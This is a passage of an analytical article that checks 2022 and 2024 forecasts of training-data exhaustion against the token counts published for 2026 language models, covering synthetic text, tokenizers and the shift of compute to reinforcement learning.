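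Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens. According to *GLM-5* (2026), about 27 trillion of these were for general pre-training and the rest were for "mid-training", a stage that uses longer documents and more specialised material. The team kept synthetic text out of its mathematics and science data, but mid-training included synthetic long documents and records of models carrying out tasks with software tools.

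*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes continuing the training of Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The two runs total about 30 trillion tokens, but some of the text in the second run may also have been in the first.

Synthetic text makes up a much larger share of the data for Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee AI. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe training it on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mixture of 20 trillion. DatologyAI, the company that prepared the data, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the mixture, about 6.5 trillion of them by having models rewrite good web pages, for example as questions and answers. If all the synthetic text went into the mixture, Trinity Large was trained on only about 10 trillion tokens of other text, no more than the forecast's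 starting value for 2024.

The other reports give further reasons for caution. SK Telecom's A.X K2 is a smaller project, with about 8.2 trillion tokens, including synthetic text, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes a diffusion model trained on some of its text more than once, and the tokens counted in *Motif 3* (2026) are unusually long.

| Model | Date | Training tokens | What the count includes |
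|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | some synthetic text in mid-training |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | about 15 trillion, after K2's 15.5 trillion | text and images |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 17 trillion | up to about 7 trillion synthetic |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 trillion | about one pass over the corpus |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | about one pass over the corpus |
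| LLaDA MoE v2 | August 2026 | 23.5 trillion | repeated text |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion | over 15 trillion with other tokenizers |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 8.2 trillion | some synthetic text |

All of these counts are far below the central projection of 58 trillion for 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion is just below the range's lower bound of 35 trillion and matches the forecast for about eight months earlier. Qwen3's 36 trillion, from 2025, is still the largest count in the two tables but barely falls within the 2026 range. The 3.7-fold rate fits much worse, giving a figure about four times as large as any these developers report.

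### Training tokens and distinct text

Developers usually report training tokens, but the forecast counts unique ones. The LLaDA MoE v2 run used about 23.5 trillion training tokens. Its developers drew two samples of 10 trillion tokens from the same collection, trained twice on a curated set of 1 trillion, and finished with about 1.5 trillion tokens of mostly long documents. If the two large samples did not overlap, the run had up to 22.5 trillion unique tokens. If the collection held little more than 10 trillion tokens and also supplied the later text, the run may have had as few as 10 trillion.

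Epoch AI's list mixes the two kinds of count. For Galactica, it gives the 110 billion tokens in the dataset, although the model went through them more than four times. Some entries seem to be in words. The list gives 1.5 trillion for Llama 2 7B and 2.0 trillion for Llama 2 70B, but Meta trained both models on 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.5 trillion words. These differences have little effect on a growth rate measured over a decade, but they matter much more when a single count is used to estimate how much of the stock a developer has used.

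A token count also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Motif 3's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, so 12.5 trillion of its tokens are equivalent to more than 15 trillion ordinary ones. Sirovatka and colleagues tried a similar method and got about 29% fewer tokens from English text, but the method did not improve their models, so they kept an ordinary tokenizer. The ordinary tokenizers they compared average between 4.6 and 4.9 bytes per token on English web text. The differences are larger in other languages. A token covers 1.26 characters of Korean in Trinity's tokenizer and 1.72 in OpenAI's gpt-oss tokenizer.

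At 2.4-fold growth a year, a 20% difference in the token count equals about two and a half months of growth. That difference could move DeepSeek-V4-Pro from just below the projected range to just inside it, but could not bring it near 58 trillion tokens.

### A count of 150 trillion and the missing counts

One entry in Epoch AI's list would overturn this result. Epoch AI lists gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150 trillion tokens. That is more than four times Qwen3's count and six times the central projection for the year.

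The list does not show where the figure comes from, but it appears to be inferred from compute. Estimates of a model's training compute C and active parameters N can be used to calculate the number of training tokens D from C = 6ND. This estimate is too high if the developer spent much of the compute on reinforcement learning, because the formula treats all the compute as training on text.

The entry for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model OpenAI released the same day, adds to the doubt because it lists 23 trillion tokens, less than a sixth of the 150 trillion. Developers who release two sizes together often train them on similar amounts of text, as Meta did for Llama 3 and DeepSeek did for V4. The 150 trillion would also exceed the 102 trillion unique tokens that the forecast expects to remain after filtering, so it would have to include a lot of repeated or synthetic text. Without a count from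 OpenAI, the figure is too uncertain to score the forecast with.

The more serious problem is that the developers of the leading closed models publish no token counts, and some developers of open models don't either. NVIDIA's description of the open model Mistral Large 3, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, marks everything about the training dataset as "Undisclosed". The largest published count is therefore only a lower bound on the largest dataset in use.

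Closed developers could easily have reached the projection. If xAI had used all of Grok 4's estimated compute to train a model on text, an overtraining factor of only 2 would have been enough to reach 58 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K3, could also be close to the projection. The summary in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, but no token count. Kimi K3 would need about 50 trillion tokens to match Kimi K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters.

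### Why the published counts stopped growing

The simplest explanation is that the developers who publish token counts have much less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a quarter as much two years later, and GLM-5 took less than a fifth.

These developers' datasets grew at least as fast as the square-root rule predicts from their compute:

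| Models | Growth in compute | Growth in text by the square-root rule | Actual growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.9 times | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4.5 to GLM-5 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

The compute for the newer models is calculated from their active parameters and tokens. A developer who was running out of text would probably train on fewer tokens than the rule predicts, and neither of these developers did.

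Developers have also moved compute out of pre-training and into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. If OpenAI also used a larger share of that compute for reinforcement learning, its demand for text may have fallen even as its models improved.

Reinforcement learning needs little text from the web because people supply a problem and a way to check the answer, and the model writes almost all the text it learns from. To train GLM-5 in mathematics and science, the team kept problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could. GLM-5 makes 32 attempts at each problem, a program or another model judges the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For software tasks, the team built more than 10,000 environments in which the model could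 try to fix or write real code.

A one-time shift of this kind reduces the demand for text by less than it reduces pre-training compute. If a developer moves half its compute to reinforcement learning and keeps the same overtraining factor, it needs 71% as much text. If compute grows fivefold a year, that delays full use by about five months. To explain the whole gap between the projected 58 trillion tokens and DeepSeek's 33 trillion, developers would have to move about two-thirds of their compute. The effect would be larger if the share moved to reinforcement learning kept rising, so that pre-training compute grew slowly or not at all.

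A third possibility is that good text has become harder to find. The GLM-5 team trained a classifier to pick out useful knowledge from web pages of middling quality, and the A.X K2 team used a vision model to recover text from PDFs. This suggests that developers value certain kinds of extra text enough to work for it. It does not show a general shortage of text, since developers would want better text even if text were plentiful.

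The size of DeepSeek's corpus fits this explanation somewhat better. If only 7.5% of the raw web stock survives filtering and deduplication, as the comparison with Nemotron-CC suggested, about 38 trillion unique tokens remain. DeepSeek's corpus is nearly that large, so a developer like DeepSeek may soon have to repeat more text or use lower-quality text. This comparison is rough because the corpus also includes code and long documents from outside the web, and may contain duplicates.

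Published token counts are not enough to tell these explanations apart. GLM-5's developers, for instance, give token counts for each stage of pre-training but do not say how much of the total compute went to reinforcement learning.

### Claims that the text had run out

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI had reached "peak data". He argued that compute keeps growing while there is only one internet to learn from.

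When he made the remark, the largest count in the tables was Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens, and Alibaba doubled it with Qwen3 four months later. If he meant that training datasets could not get any larger, he was wrong. He may have meant only that the supply of new human text could no longer keep up with compute. The lack of growth since April 2025 is consistent with that, but also with the other explanations.

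Models also kept improving. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and practical tasks. *GLM-5* reports that the model scored 50 on this index, up from 42 for the previous version, GLM-4.7, and was the first open model to reach 50. This is weak evidence about the supply of text, because reinforcement learning and other changes also raise the score.

DeepSeek's comparison of its base models, which it tested before reinforcement learning, gives a better indication:

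| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| MMLU | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

V4-Flash did better than V3.2 on most tests, even though it has less than half as many parameters. DeepSeek attributes this to better data, architecture and training, so more text can explain only part of the gain.

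The difference between V4-Flash and V4-Pro is more relevant to the argument about peak data. V4-Pro was trained on almost the same amount of text but scored 25 points higher on the factual questions, so a larger model can evidently still learn much more from a similar amount. The comparison does not test undertraining, because V4-Pro still had far more than 20 tokens per active parameter.

### The verdict on the 2022 forecast

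The 2022 forecast was accurate about demand. In its central projections, datasets reached the estimated stock of 10 trillion tokens in early and mid 2024. Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion.

The estimate of the stock was much too low. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens alone would not prove this, because they could include repeated text, but Qwen3's 36 trillion are well above even the top of the estimated range, 17 trillion words or about 21 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's figure of more than 32 trillion tokens is stronger evidence because it is the size of a corpus, not the length of a training run. If that corpus held only 10 trillion distinct tokens, each would have to appear more than three times on average. Some of the text may be synthetic, but that probably doesn't account for most of the difference, because DeepSeek tried to remove machine-made web text.

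Developers kept enlarging their datasets and improving their models after reaching 10 trillion tokens. The forecasters were therefore right about when datasets would reach this size, but wrong that high-quality text would run short then. They gave only about a 20% chance that progress would slow significantly by 2040. That question is still open, and nothing since has contradicted their estimate.

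### An interim score for the 2024 forecast

On growth, the 2024 forecast was too low for 2025 and looks too high for 2026. If the largest dataset really is about 33 trillion tokens, the date of full use moves back, though not by much unless growth stays slow:

| Yearly growth from 33 trillion tokens in 2026 | Years to reach 400 trillion | Full use |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold, the historical trend | 2.9 | about 2029 |
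| 2-fold, the compute-based projection | 3.6 | about 2030 |
| 1.4-fold, the rise in the largest count since Llama 3 | 7.1 | about 2033 |

The first two dates are within the forecast's 80% interval of 2026 to 2032, and the third is just outside it. The 1.4-fold rate assumes that no developer trained on more than 36 trillion tokens between April 2025 and October 2026, which is doubtful given how little the largest developers disclose.

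DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training tokens amount to 8% of the forecasters' estimated stock of 400 trillion tokens, or 22% of the 150 trillion that remains at the lower survival rate. None of the developers in the tables has come close to using the full stock at either size. This is evidence against the earliest dates in the forecast's range, but only weak evidence about whether the true stock is 150 trillion or 400 trillion tokens.

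The forecast predicts a slowdown only after developers have used all the available text, so slower dataset growth before then cannot confirm it. The next useful test of the growth claim is the size of the largest dataset in 2027, which is projected to be between 65 trillion and 275 trillion tokens. A count below 65 trillion would be strong evidence against the historical trend only if the dataset's developer had frontier-scale compute.
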